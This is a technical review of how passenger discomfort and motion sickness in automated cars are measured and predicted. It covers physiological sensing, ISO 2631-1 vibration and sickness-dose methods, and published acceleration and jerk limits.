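The procedure may have exaggerated the effect. Each person did all four drives twice. In the first round, everyone did the drives without a pedestrian before those with one, so the pedestrian came as a surprise. The false warning about hitting a pedestrian came before the second round.

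Scharringa analysed the track experiment on which the simulator drives were based. Thirty-two passengers rode in a real car with a hidden driver through five situations, including a pedestrian crossing, roadworks and another car cutting in. They felt safer and more comfortable in situations with a pedestrian than in those with another vehicle, and it made no significant difference whether the pedestrian crossed or stood still. This is consistent with the simulator result, since even a pedestrian who stands still might step out, but it leaves the size of the effect on real roads uncertain.

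### Faces that did not show fear

Van Elburg and colleagues looked for facial reactions only in the drive that caused the most discomfort, the dynamic one with the pedestrian. They analysed 24 of the 32 participants and excluded the other eight because their comfort ratings were inconsistent or the software could not read their faces reliably, for example when they wore glasses or looked down.

Fifteen of the 24 participants showed no detectable facial reaction. Of the nine who did, eight looked happy at some point and four looked surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression and made up only 0.19% of the software's total confidence scores, compared with 3.10% for happiness and 92.02% for a neutral face. The happy expressions typically came after the pedestrian had crossed, so they may have shown relief. When the nine saw the same drive again, only one reacted as strongly as before, although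 the comfort ratings were fairly consistent between rounds.

Poor software could produce the same pattern. This program often mistakes fear for sadness or surprise, and another that the researchers tried labelled every face neutral, even when someone pulled exaggerated expressions. They therefore checked the videos by eye and found no obvious reactions that the chosen program had missed, so most faces really were still. Participants knew they were in a simulator, which may have kept them calm, but their ratings still dropped. Van Elburg and colleagues also cite a 2016 simulator study by Wintersberger and others, in which software found no fear in 31,180 images of passengers.

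Tracking facial muscle movements gives a more encouraging result than looking for emotions. In *Multi-camera Face Tracking for Estimating User's Discomfort with Automated Vehicle Operations*, Beggiato, Rauh and Krems (2021) filmed 81 people during the same approach to a truck. On average, people pressed and stretched their lips, opened their eyes wider and blinked less. The researchers interpreted these changes as tension, surprise and close attention, which people can show without looking afraid.

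However, these changes appeared only after averaging, and Beggiato and colleagues say that detecting discomfort in an individual remains difficult. The averages are also less certain than they look, because the researchers counted each camera's recording separately. This turned 192 periods of discomfort into 428 sequences, although several views of one face are not independent evidence.

### Predicting ratings from skin conductance

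Van Elburg and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the position of the comfort knob from the preceding five seconds of data. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within a margin of the true rating. The margin was one point for a rating of 5 and grew to two points at either end of the scale from 0 to 10. They trained the network on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

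| Inputs | Correct within the margin | Mean error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 62.9% | 1.33 |
| Skin conductance | 55.5% | 1.66 |
| Both | 65.1% | 1.35 |
| Both, plus time to collision | 60.9% | 1.43 |

Adding skin conductance to acceleration raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points but slightly increased the mean error. This is a small gain for a sensor that passengers have to wear on their fingers.

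The test was also easy. Every participant experienced the same recorded drives, so the training data included nearly all the test motions. The five-second stretches overlapped too, so a test example could share much of its data with a training example. In a stricter test, the researchers trained the network on all but one person and then predicted that person's ratings, repeating this for 14 people. The predictions correlated significantly with the ratings of all 14 when the input was acceleration. With skin conductance alone, the correlations were much weaker and were significant for 11. These results show that the network works for new people on drives used in training, but not that it would work on a different road.

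Using skin conductance from the track data, Scharringa classified driving as calm or aggressive and was right 88.6% of the time, though an accelerometer can identify aggressive driving more cheaply. Skin conductance also correlated with passengers' ratings of comfort and safety, but these correlations largely disappeared among rides driven in the same style. Aggressive driving apparently made people sweat more and give lower ratings, which creates a correlation even if sweating is a poor indicator of how comfortable a particular ride was.

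Predicting the ratings themselves was harder. After adjusting the model to each passenger, Scharringa predicted the exact comfort rating on a five-point scale 58.1% of the time. Counting predictions within one point as correct raised this to 88.5%. That standard is lenient because most ratings were favourable, and a model that always predicted 4 would be counted as correct for every rating of 3, 4 or 5.

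The personal adjustment improved accuracy substantially, which suggests that a working system would have to learn each passenger's reactions, though perhaps not often. In the study that repeated simulated drives after a year, Beggiato and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between people's discomfort ratings on two drives behind a truck, even though the second approach was closer. Passengers' bodily reactions may be less stable than their ratings.

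### Larger sets of measurements

Few research groups have published their recordings, so most new studies must collect their own. *TRUCE-AV* (2025) is a public dataset from 31 people who each took two simulated drives of 11 to 12 minutes. It contains heart rate, gaze direction, emotion scores from a camera, continuous discomfort ratings and occasional trust ratings. Events during the drives range from an ambulance in a tunnel to a funny podcast, which is useful because alarm and amusement can both cause arousal.

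The first models trained on the bodily data predicted comfort poorly, and the best explained about 17% of the variation in discomfort ratings. Average errors make the models look more accurate than they are, because participants were comfortable most of the time. A simple linear model that explained only 1% of the variation was off by just 4.5 points out of 100 on average.

Trust seemed far easier to predict, with an accuracy of 94% on a ten-point scale, but the test probably overstated the model's accuracy. The inputs were ten-second windows that started a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows were almost identical. The researchers also filled the gaps between trust ratings with straight lines. Unless they kept each person's data in either the training or the test set, the model could score well by recognising a face and a stretch of the drive. Testing it on people who were not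 in the training data would show whether the accuracy was inflated.

Devriendt and colleagues built a similar platform in a real car. It has six cameras, five radars, a laser scanner and accelerometers, and the passenger wears heart, skin and eye sensors and turns a comfort dial. All the devices share a clock, so researchers can see which change came first. In one example from a test with 23 passengers and three driving styles, time to collision dipped during braking, the comfort score fell, and skin conductance rose only afterwards. The published results are only qualitative so far, and responses varied widely between passengers.

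Passengers on a real road can also feel clear discomfort with little change in heart rate. In *Measuring the Perception of Comfort in Acceleration Variation* (Karjanto, Wils and colleagues, 2022), 14 students played a game on a tablet while riding around a campus. On a scale from 1 to 5, average discomfort stayed between 1.3 and 1.7 during a gentle ride, but rose from 1.3 to 2.9 over the first nine minutes of an assertive one. Heart rate accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in discomfort and was not a statistically significant predictor. The average heart rates, 127 and 131 beats per minute, seem high for seated students, so measurement errors may have hidden a relationship.

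### Brain signals in a planner

Zhang and colleagues used brain signals to train a planner. Ten people aged 18 to 29 wore sensors on their foreheads and watched a simulated car on a screen as the car ahead braked, another vehicle cut in or a pedestrian crossed. They pressed a key whenever the situation felt risky. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each person to recognise these moments from four seconds of brain data. The classifiers' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on risky and safe moments, was 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

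The planner learned by trial and error. Whenever the classifier reported risk, a conventional car-following rule took over:

acceleration = (1 − k) × planner's choice + k × rule's choice

Here k is 1 when the classifier detects risk and 0 otherwise. When k was 1, the planner also learned to imitate the rule's outputs. In later runs without this help, it drove with less jerk than a planner trained alone, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that it was more comfortable.

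This is circular as evidence about comfort. Passengers' reactions are worth measuring because motion data may not capture how a ride feels, yet the researchers judged comfort by average jerk alone. They collected no comfort ratings, and the participants could not have felt the jerk because they were watching a screen. If jerk were a sufficient measure of comfort, the planner could have learned to reduce it without brain sensors.

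It is also unclear whether the brain signals caused the improvement. The car-following rule brakes sensibly, and the planner might have learned as much if the rule had been triggered by a short time to collision rather than by brain signals. Zhang and colleagues compared their method only with a planner that had no help and 30 practice runs per situation, which they admit was too few to find the best way of driving. A fair test would add a planner trained with the time-to-collision trigger, then ask passengers which planner was most comfortable after real rides with each.

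## Standards for vibration and motion sickness

Vibration engineers can estimate discomfort from a vehicle's recorded acceleration, without questionnaires or skin sensors. They measured in laboratories how strongly people react to motion of different frequencies and directions, and built filters from the average reactions. Applying these filters to the acceleration record gives a number that is supposed to reflect how the ride feels.

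The best-known filters come from *Mechanical vibration and shock* (1997), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that is usually called ISO 2631-1. It treats comfort and motion sickness separately because fast shaking feels unpleasant at once, while slow swaying makes people ill over time. The comfort method covers frequencies from 0.5 to 80 hertz (Hz), or back-and-forth cycles per second. The sickness method covers 0.1 to 0.5 Hz, where each cycle lasts 2 to 10 seconds.

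### From the seat to a comfort band

The procedure starts by measuring vibration where it enters a seated passenger's body, at the seat surface, the seat back and the floor under the feet. On a soft seat, the sensor goes between the cushion and the passenger's sitting bones, because a cushion amplifies some frequencies and absorbs others. Engineers usually mount an automated vehicle's own accelerometer on the car's body instead. ISO permits this when direct measurement isn't feasible, but the analyst must then know how the structure and the seat transmit vibration to the passenger.

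The sensor records forward, sideways and vertical acceleration separately. The analyst then filters each signal to give the most weight to the frequencies people are most sensitive to. The result is called frequency-weighted acceleration. The filter for vertical motion at the seat, called Wk, gives nearly full weight to frequencies between about 4 and 10 Hz, but about half weight at 1 Hz. The filter for forward and sideways motion, called Wd, gives full weight at about 1 Hz and a quarter at 8 Hz.

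The next step reduces each filtered record to a single number, the root mean square (r.m.s.):

a = √[(1/T) ∫ a_w(t)² dt]

Here a_w(t) is the weighted acceleration at time t, and T is the length of the recording. Squaring stops accelerations in opposite directions from cancelling out. A seat that alternates between 0.4 m/s² upwards and 0.4 m/s² downwards has an average acceleration of zero but an r.m.s. of 0.4 m/s².

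The analyst then combines the three directions:

total = √(k_x²a_x² + k_y²a_y² + k_z²a_z²)

The letters x, y and z stand for forward, sideways and vertical motion. The multipliers k allow for differences in sensitivity. For comfort, all three are 1 at the seat surface. At the seat back, they are 0.8 forward, 0.5 sideways and 0.4 vertically. If the weighted values at the seat surface are 0.2 m/s² forward, 0.15 m/s² sideways and 0.4 m/s² vertically, the total is √(0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.16), or about 0.47 m/s².

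Finally, the analyst looks up the total in a list of likely reactions.

| Total weighted acceleration (m/s²) | Likely reaction |
|---|---|
| Below 0.315 | Not uncomfortable |
| 0.315 to 0.63 | A little uncomfortable |
| 0.5 to 1 | Fairly uncomfortable |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | Uncomfortable |
| 1.25 to 2.5 | Very uncomfortable |
| Above 2 | Extremely uncomfortable |

The ride in the example rates as "a little uncomfortable". The bands overlap, so a ride at 0.55 m/s² could count as either "a little uncomfortable" or "fairly uncomfortable". The bands are also not limits. In 1997, ISO deleted the previous edition's exposure boundaries and left others to set limits if they wished.

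### Shocks and the vibration dose value

An average over several minutes can hide the jolt from a pothole. To check for this, the analyst calculates the crest factor, the highest weighted peak divided by the r.m.s. value. ISO considers the basic method normally sufficient up to a crest factor of 9, but warns that it may underestimate discomfort from occasional shocks even below that. An amendment, ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock* (2010), notes that the crest factor can also rise as the recording gets longer, because a large peak becomes more likely.

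For rides with shocks, the standard offers the vibration dose value (VDV):

VDV = [∫ a_w(t)⁴ dt]^(1/4)

The fourth power makes brief, strong jolts count far more than they do in the r.m.s. value. Analysts can instead use the running r.m.s., typically calculating it over one second at a time and keeping the highest result.

Suppose a car shakes steadily for a minute, its weighted acceleration alternating between +0.3 and −0.3 m/s². On a second run it also hits a pothole, which raises the weighted acceleration to 3 m/s² for a fifth of a second.

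| | Without the pothole | With the pothole |
|---|---|---|
| R.m.s. over the minute (m/s²) | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Highest one-second r.m.s. (m/s²) | 0.30 | 1.37 |
| Vibration dose value (m/s^1.75) | 0.83 | 2.02 |

The pothole raises the r.m.s. value by only 15%, just enough to move the ride from "not uncomfortable" to "a little uncomfortable", but more than doubles the vibration dose value. The crest factor is about 8.7, below the threshold of 9, so that check would not have flagged the problem. The standard also recommends the additional methods when the ratio of the vibration dose value to the r.m.s. value times the fourth root of the duration exceeds 1.75, as it does here, at 2.1.

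The comfort bands apply only to r.m.s. values. The vibration dose value can therefore show that one ride has worse jolts than another, but not whether passengers would call either ride uncomfortable.

### How much the comfort bands can tell

According to the standard, the same vibration may be unacceptable in one situation and pleasant or exhilarating in another. The bands describe likely reactions in public transport, which also depend on how long passengers expect to travel and whether they hope to read, write or eat. ISO also lists the influence of age, posture, experience, expectation, arousal and whether the person is driving. A passenger trying to type in an automated car, for example, may object to vibration they would hardly have noticed while driving.

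The comfort bands also do not depend on the length of the ride. In the 1985 edition, ISO assumed that the effects of vibration on health, work and comfort all depended on exposure time in the same way. It later dropped this assumption because laboratory research did not support it. A total of 0.47 m/s² now falls in the same band after five minutes as after two hours, although few passengers would consider those rides equally comfortable.

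Averaging can also make a ride seem more comfortable than it was. If a car shakes at 0.4 m/s² for ten minutes and then stands still in traffic for another ten, its r.m.s. value falls to 0.28 m/s², which moves the ride into the best comfort band. ISO advises that periods with different characteristics may need separate analysis, which would prevent this.

Very short recordings are unreliable. In the standard's example for random vibration, a recording must last at least 227 seconds to keep the measurement error below 3 decibels with 90% confidence when the analysis goes down to 0.5 Hz. A lane change or a stop lasts only a few seconds, so the standard is not well suited to judging single manoeuvres, though researchers have tested its filters on single pulses of acceleration.

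The main difficulty for a planner is that the comfort method mostly measures road vibration, which the planner can influence only by slowing down. Much of the motion from braking and cornering is below 0.5 Hz, which the comfort filters suppress. Two planners that brake and corner very differently could therefore get almost the same comfort band on the same road.

### Sensory conflict

The slow motion that the comfort filters suppress is the kind that makes people sick. The usual explanation is sensory conflict, the mismatch between predicted and actual sensations described earlier. The senses can also conflict with one another. A passenger reading in the back of a car sees a still page while the inner ear senses the car turning and stopping. Canals in the inner ear sense rotation, and other organs there sense straight-line acceleration and tilt.

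If sensory conflict causes motion sickness, people should also get sick when they see movement but don't feel it. Irmak, de Winkel and Happee (2025), in *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*, tested this with 22 people sitting on a stationary chair. A virtual reality headset showed them a street scene that rotated steadily and periodically tilted. On average, they reported more sickness after at most ten minutes of this than after up to an hour of reading in a moving car.

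Expectation may also affect motion sickness outside vehicles. Souman, Bos and Bloothoofd (2025), in *Motion sickness predictions for floating wind turbine motion data*, note that people in tall buildings get sick from swaying that is weak by the standards of ships and cars. They suggest this may be because people do not expect buildings to move.

### The MISC scale and the motion sickness dose

Researchers usually track sickness with the MISC, short for Misery Scale or Motion Illness Symptoms Classification. Passengers can give a score in a second or two, so researchers can ask repeatedly during a ride.

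| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No problems |
| 1 | Uneasiness without specific symptoms |
| 2 to 5 | Symptoms such as dizziness, warmth, headache or sweating, from vague to severe, without nausea |
| 6 to 8 | Slight, moderate or severe nausea |
| 9 | Retching |
| 10 | Vomiting |

The scores are in order of severity, but the steps between them are not necessarily equal, so averages should be interpreted with care. A mean of 3 could come from a group in which everyone has a slight headache, or from one in which half feel fine and half are nauseous.

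ISO 2631-1 takes a different approach and predicts sickness from motion alone. The analyst filters the vertical acceleration with a third filter, Wf, which peaks at about 0.16 Hz, and calculates the motion sickness dose value (MSDV):

MSDV = √[∫ a_w(t)² dt]

The dose, unlike an r.m.s. value, is not divided by time, so it keeps growing during the ride. If the weighted acceleration has a constant r.m.s. value a, the dose is a × √T. Doubling the acceleration therefore increases the dose as much as making the ride four times as long. The previous edition, ISO (1985), expressed the same trade-off as a²t = constant.

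A simple rule converts the dose into the percentage of people expected to vomit:

percentage vomiting = dose ÷ 3

The factor of one third applies to a population with equal numbers of men and women who are not used to the motion. For a weighted acceleration of 0.5 m/s² lasting 30 minutes (1,800 seconds), the dose is 0.5 × √1,800, or about 21 m/s^1.5, so the rule predicts that about 7% of people will vomit. After two hours of the same motion, the dose would be 42 m/s^1.5 and the prediction 14%.

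The rule cannot hold for doses above 300, where it would give a vomiting rate of more than 100%. Souman and colleagues also question its accuracy for very small doses.

### Why the rule fits cars poorly

The standard's sickness model comes from seasickness research, using data from people moving up and down. In a car, most of the slow motion is horizontal. Irmak and colleagues recorded acceleration on urban and rural roads around Delft and found that slow vertical motion was minor, even though the route had speed bumps. Applying the standard as written would leave out nearly all the motion from braking and cornering.

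Analysts can calculate a dose for each direction and combine the three doses as they would for vibration. Souman and colleagues did this with equal multipliers, but they note that nobody has validated the rule for horizontal motion.

Vomiting is also a poor outcome to predict for car passengers. Most would ask to stop, or avoid the service in future, long before they reached that point. To predict milder symptoms, the research institute TNO developed a new model from simulator experiments with 107 people. They sat in closed cabins that moved forwards and backwards, sideways or up and down, and gave a MISC score every two minutes. Sessions ended after 20 minutes, or earlier if someone scored above 6. Souman and colleagues give the resulting formula:

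P(MISC > c) = Φ(β₁ + β₂ × dose)

This is the probability that a person's score exceeds a chosen level c. Φ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so the prediction cannot exceed 100%. The values of β depend on how susceptible the people are, and β₁ also depends on c.

The model's frequency filter peaks at 0.23 Hz instead of the standard's 0.16 Hz and gives more weight to faster motion, up to about 5 Hz. This suggests the standard underestimates how much moderately fast motion contributes to early symptoms. The model also gives sideways motion less weight than forward or vertical motion, but this is less certain because two thirds of the people in the sideways experiment had taken part in the forward one only weeks earlier and may have got used to the simulator.

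The share of people with early symptoms can be much larger than the share who vomit. Souman and colleagues applied both models to the simulated motion of floating wind turbines, assuming that maintenance engineers spent three hours at the top. The TNO model predicted that about half of them would have some symptom, about 5% would feel nauseous, and almost none would vomit. The standard's rule predicted that between 0 and 5% would vomit. An analyst who used only that rule might conclude that the motion was nearly harmless. Nobody has measured sickness on these turbines, and the three-hour predictions extrapolate from much shorter experiments.

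### Passengers in real cars

Most recent road experiments used human drivers, but their participants, like passengers of an automated car, had no control and often no view of the road. In the drive around Delft by Irmak and colleagues, 22 people with an average age of 26 sat in the back and read short texts on a laptop. They gave a MISC score every 30 seconds for up to an hour. If someone reached 6, the driver stopped until they recovered, and a second 6 ended the experiment. The researchers averaged each person's scores up to the first 6 or the end of the drive, and the median of these averages was 2.1. A typical participant reading in ordinary traffic therefore had vague symptoms but no nausea most of the time.

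The motion in this experiment was even slower than one would expect from the standard. Forward acceleration was concentrated between 0.01 and 0.04 Hz, or one cycle every 25 to 100 seconds, and sideways acceleration between 0.01 and 0.1 Hz. Irmak and colleagues conclude that research on car sickness should focus on these low frequencies. But the standard's filter gives them very little weight, multiplying acceleration at 0.02 Hz by only 0.024. Either the filter is wrong for cars, or the sickness came from weaker motion at higher frequencies. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, because the filter weights acceleration at 0.2 Hz about 40 times as heavily as at 0.02 Hz, and the TNO experiments also point to a peak near 0.2 Hz. The road data cannot show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not vary the frequency.

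Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving*, controlled the motion more closely. Twenty-four women watched videos on a tablet in the back of electric cars, behind curtains that hid the road. Professional drivers repeatedly drove a 7 km loop for 30 minutes, while the car's control system followed a set pattern of acceleration or braking. The study tested 13 patterns, each on a different day. The average MISC score rose from almost zero after two minutes to about 3.0 after 18 minutes. It then levelled off, reaching 3.4 in rides with strong acceleration and 3.7 in rides with regenerative braking, in which the electric motor slows the car.

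This curve has a different shape from that of the motion sickness dose. With constant motion, the dose after two minutes is a third of its value after 18 minutes, whereas these passengers had hardly any symptoms after two minutes. This does not refute the formula, because MISC scores need not rise in proportion to the dose, but it suggests that a short test ride may be of very little use for predicting sickness on a longer one.

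The rides with braking were gentler by the usual kinematic measures. Their target decelerations were 1.0 to 2.0 m/s², with jerk of 0.7 to 6.5 m/s³, while the other rides had peak accelerations of 2.0 to 2.9 m/s² and jerk of 4.9 to 14.7 m/s³. Yet passengers felt no better in the braking rides, and possibly slightly worse. The difference was small (0.3 points), and three women took part only in the braking rides, so it is not good evidence that braking is more sickening. The comparison does show that halving the jerk need not reduce sickness.

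### Reading, losing the view and individual differences

Neither experiment can show how much of the sickness was due to looking at a screen or losing the view, because none of the car rides let passengers watch the road. A slalom experiment by Irmak and others compared rides with and without a view out. *Personalizing motion sickness models*, which re-analyses the data, reports average final MISC scores of 5.3 for passengers who could see out and 3.3 for those who could not. These scores are probably reversed, because Irmak and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that passengers get sick particularly when their eyes are off the road.

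If so, losing the view added about two points and brought the average passenger close to nausea. The true difference may have been larger, because the experiment ended for anyone who reached 6. But a slalom is much harsher than normal driving, so the effect in everyday traffic could be smaller.

The type of activity also seems to affect motion sickness. Irmak and colleagues cite a road study by Metzulat and others in which passengers felt somewhat sicker during a task with moving images than during a listening task.

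People also differ widely in how easily they get sick. Researchers often pick susceptible people so that there are symptoms to measure. Kim and colleagues screened 617 people with a questionnaire about past motion sickness and invited only women with a score of at least 50, slightly above the population average. *SimPath* (2025) tested a display for reading in a car on 15 people of medium or high susceptibility. Average sickness scores from such groups probably overstate how sick ordinary passengers would feel.

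Even so, four of the 24 women had peak scores that averaged less than 2 across the braking rides. Differences between the women were also fairly stable from day to day.

The questionnaire gives some indication of who will get sick. In the Delft experiment, its scores correlated 0.60 with the symptoms people reported after the drive. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the correlations with MISC scores were only 0.18 to 0.32 and not statistically significant. One likely reason is that their experiment had excluded people with low questionnaire scores, which narrowed the range of scores.

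Kim and colleagues had more success with a physical test. They spun each woman in a chair in the dark and measured how long her eyes kept responding after a change in rotation, which indicates how long the brain retains a signal of turning. Women with longer responses tended to have higher peak scores in the braking rides (correlation 0.45). This fits the theory of sensory conflict, since a signal that lasts longer can conflict with what the eyes see for longer. Few passengers would agree to a hospital test before a taxi ride, so a questionnaire or a record of their earlier rides is a more realistic way to adapt the driving.

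### Smooth rides that make people sick

The vibration researcher Michael Griffin uses the example of a passenger holding a drink to show how much frequency matters. Vertical vibration of 0.5 m/s² at 4 Hz may make the drink hard to hold without spilling, but causes no motion sickness. At 0.25 Hz, the same acceleration hardly disturbs the drink but may make the passenger feel sick.

The same contrast can arise between two car rides. Suppose one car follows traffic on a smooth road, and its speed swings about 3 km/h above and below the average in a five-second cycle. Its acceleration peaks at only 1 m/s² and its jerk at about 1.3 m/s³. The road adds 0.25 m/s² of weighted vertical vibration. A second car travels at a steady speed over cobbles, which shake it vertically at 5 Hz with an r.m.s. acceleration of 1 m/s². Each ride lasts 30 minutes.

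| | Surging on a smooth road | Steady speed on cobbles |
|---|---|---|
| Total weighted acceleration for comfort | 0.30 m/s² | 1.04 m/s² |
| Comfort band | Not uncomfortable | Uncomfortable |
| Motion sickness dose | 30 m/s^1.5 | Almost 0 |
| Expected vomiting | 10% | Almost 0% |

The surging car falls in the best comfort band because the comfort filter for forward motion reduces acceleration at 0.2 Hz to about a quarter of its value, while the sickness filter leaves it almost unchanged. The 10% is only a rough indication because it comes from applying the rule for vertical motion to forward motion, but the contrast between the two rides does not depend on the exact figure.

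Such a rhythm is common in stop-and-go traffic. *Just 1-min exposure to a pure tone at 100 Hz* describes a procedure for making people carsick within three minutes, in which they read in the back seat while the car repeatedly drives 5 to 30 m and stops for a second. If the car accelerates and brakes at about 2 m/s², a typical cycle takes roughly seven or eight seconds, or about 0.13 Hz. An automated car that repeatedly closes up to the vehicle ahead and then drops back could make its passengers sick in much the same way, even if it never brakes hard.

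Some planner developers now report the motion sickness dose. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that their method cut the dose by 65.87% compared with the best alternative. The dose is a better target for a planner than vibration because it depends on how the car brakes, accelerates and turns. But the result comes from simulated roundabouts without passengers. A car that takes 20 seconds to drive through a roundabout completes only four cycles of motion at 0.2 Hz, while passengers in Kim and colleagues' study needed many minutes to develop clear symptoms.

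The size of such a reduction also depends on the filter and the directions included. ISO (1999), an amendment to the standard for measuring instruments, requires anyone quoting a weighted acceleration to state the filter and the averaging method. Comparing doses requires the same information, since a planner that suppresses motion at 1 Hz would reduce the dose much more under the TNO filter than under the standard's. Because sickness accumulates, developers also need to calculate the dose over a complete trip, including the traffic lights and queues between the roundabouts.

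## Acceleration and jerk in single manoeuvres

A hard stop pushes the passenger forward for only a few seconds, so it hardly changes a vibration average or a motion sickness dose, but it may still be the worst moment of the trip. *Occupants' comfort* (Papaioannou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats such moments separately from continuous vibration and describes braking, lane changes and the start of a bend as brief pulses that cause acute discomfort.

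Engineers usually limit the peak acceleration and jerk of these pulses to keep them comfortable, and some driving benchmarks use similar limits to score comfort. Published limits differ widely, from less than 1 to 5 m/s² for acceleration and from about 0.4 to 5 m/s³ for jerk. Some come from tests with passengers, while others have little to do with comfort.

### Where the published limits come from

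Hoberock (1976), in *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles*, reviewed eleven studies of vehicles speeding up or braking. Steady accelerations of about 1.1 to 1.5 m/s² were acceptable in most of them. Hoberock thought that jerk above about 2.9 m/s³ was unlikely to be acceptable on most public transport, but warned that the studies differed too much to justify any particular combination of acceleration and jerk.

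Most of the studies relied on people's opinions, but the raters were often not typical passengers. In one study they were eight department heads or their assistants at General Motors' test track, and in another they were the twelve members of a British Railways track committee. Such people may be unusually tolerant. When laboratory staff and transport specialists rated the same automated shuttles, the specialists gave milder ratings than the other men in nine of ten comparisons.

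Hoberock's range also reflects the needs of standing passengers on trains and buses, and car drivers regularly exceed it. Of nearly 9,000 brake applications by drivers of a pool car at the University of Michigan, 35% had a peak deceleration above about 1.5 m/s². The General Motors raters classed a stop from 113 km/h with an average deceleration of 2.6 m/s² as comfortable.

A Japanese railway experiment shows that jerk limits are especially hard to set because they depend far more than acceleration limits on how many passengers they are meant to satisfy. About 40 male students rated a train's deceleration in some runs and the jerk at the end of the stop in others. Among those sitting facing forwards, the average rating reached the limit for normal braking at a deceleration of 1.9 m/s² or a jerk of about 12 m/s³. To allow for more sensitive riders, the researcher also calculated where the average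 plus one standard deviation reached the same limit. This lowered the deceleration by about a quarter, to 1.4 m/s², but the jerk by three quarters, to 2.9 m/s³.

Limits for sideways motion come partly from research on Swedish trains. Förstberg's *Ride comfort and motion sickness in tilting trains* describes an experiment with about 75 seated people. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reports that Förstberg found 20% of passengers reported discomfort at a peak sideways acceleration of 0.84 m/s² and a peak jerk of 0.42 m/s³, and 50% did at 1.18 m/s² and 0.6 m/s³. An earlier Swedish study found that people walking through a train tolerated the least acceleration and jerk, and seated people the most.

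Car standards allow much stronger motion. ISO has a standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Depending on speed, the standard allows acceleration of 2 to 4 m/s², deceleration of 3.5 to 5 m/s², and jerk of 2.5 to 5 m/s³ during braking. De Winkel and colleagues point out that ISO gives no empirical grounds for these values.

UN Regulation 79, which governs steering systems, limits sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² for systems that keep a car in its lane. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) describes a proposal to let them reach 4.2 m/s² for up to two seconds if the curvature of a bend changed unexpectedly. The proposal was meant to help cars cope with bends, not to make passengers comfortable. The Netherlands opposed it, and its sponsors have withdrawn it.

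| Where the limit applies | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Public transport, speeding up or braking | 1.1 to 1.5 m/s², jerk 2.9 m/s³ | Survey of eleven studies, mostly with passengers or volunteers |
| Swedish trains, sideways | 0.84 m/s², jerk 0.42 m/s³ | Level at which 20% of passengers reported discomfort |
| Adaptive cruise control, braking | 3.5 to 5 m/s², jerk 2.5 to 5 m/s³ | No evidence given |
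| Lane-keeping systems, sideways | 3 m/s² | Approval rule for steering systems |

A car could comply with the ISO and UN limits and still be very uncomfortable. Researchers who design planners also disagree about what counts as comfortable. *Research on the Comfort of Vehicle Passengers Considering the Vehicle Motion State* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) cites a lane-change controller that limited acceleration to about 1.5 m/s² and a collision-avoidance system whose designers considered deceleration of up to 4 m/s² comfortable.

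### How filtering changes a jerk value

Two jerk limits with the same value may not be equivalent, because researchers smooth acceleration data in different ways. Suppose a car's deceleration rises steadily to 2 m/s², and an analyst replaces each reading with the average over the surrounding second. The table shows the peak jerk for four build-up times.

| Time for braking to build up | Actual jerk | Jerk after smoothing |
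|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 20 m/s³ | 2 m/s³ |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s³ | 2 m/s³ |
| 1 s | 2 m/s³ | 2 m/s³ |
| 2 s | 1 m/s³ | 1 m/s³ |

After smoothing, a violent jab at the brakes has the same jerk as braking that builds up over one second. All four manoeuvres would then meet Hoberock's limit of 2.9 m/s³, although two exceed it without smoothing.

Smoothing acceleration data reduces sensor noise, but it may also remove motion that passengers feel. In a study of everyday driving that averaged acceleration over one second, 99% of the jerk values were below 2.6 m/s³. De Winkel and colleagues suspected that this kind of smoothing had removed some uncomfortable jerks, so they tested values up to 15 m/s³.

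Kufver and Förstberg (2004), in *Dynamic vehicle response versus virtual transitions*, used several methods to calculate peak sideways jerk and acceleration for one simulated motion, a railway coach travelling at 100 km/h over track that changed abruptly from straight to curved. Peak jerk was 1.43 m/s³ when calculated over a tenth of a second, 0.92 m/s³ over a full second, and 1.08 m/s³ after filtering out changes faster than 0.3 Hz. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.98 to 1.37 m/s², depending on the filter. The simulation involved no passengers, so it cannot show which value best reflects discomfort.

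Some limits apply to a calculated jerk, not a measured one. For German trams, engineers check the limit of 0.67 m/s³ with a formula based on speed, the sideways acceleration in the bend and the distance between the sets of wheels. In Kufver and Förstberg's simulations, this formula greatly overestimated the jerk at high speeds.

The filter also strongly affected Förstberg's thresholds. De Winkel and colleagues report that a different combination of filters lowered the acceleration threshold from 0.84 to 0.52 m/s² and raised the jerk threshold from 0.42 to 1.18 m/s³. An engineer who uses either pair of thresholds without the matching filters could therefore set limits that are far too high or too low.

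*Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites 0.84 m/s² and 0.42 m/s³ as the levels at which discomfort begins in automated vehicles. These are the figures from Swedish trains, but the paper does not mention a filter, so the limits may already be in use for unfiltered motion. A planner that applied the jerk limit this way would need at least 6.4 s to move 3.5 m sideways into the next lane.

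Regulators have tried to make measurements easier to compare. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments* lists a 2020 amendment to UN Regulation 79 that specifies filters for the sideways acceleration tests and requires at least 100 readings a second. Testers must also state where in the vehicle they measured the acceleration.

### Discomfort ratings for 136 pulses

De Winkel and colleagues used a simulator to test how acceleration and jerk affect discomfort. Their 23 participants were university staff and students with an average age of 29. They sat in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform, with their eyes closed, and felt 136 acceleration pulses in random order. The pulses went forwards, backwards, left or right, with peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks of 1 to 15 m/s³. In some pulses the acceleration followed a sine wave (sinusoidal pulses),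 and in others it rose and fell in straight lines (triangular pulses).

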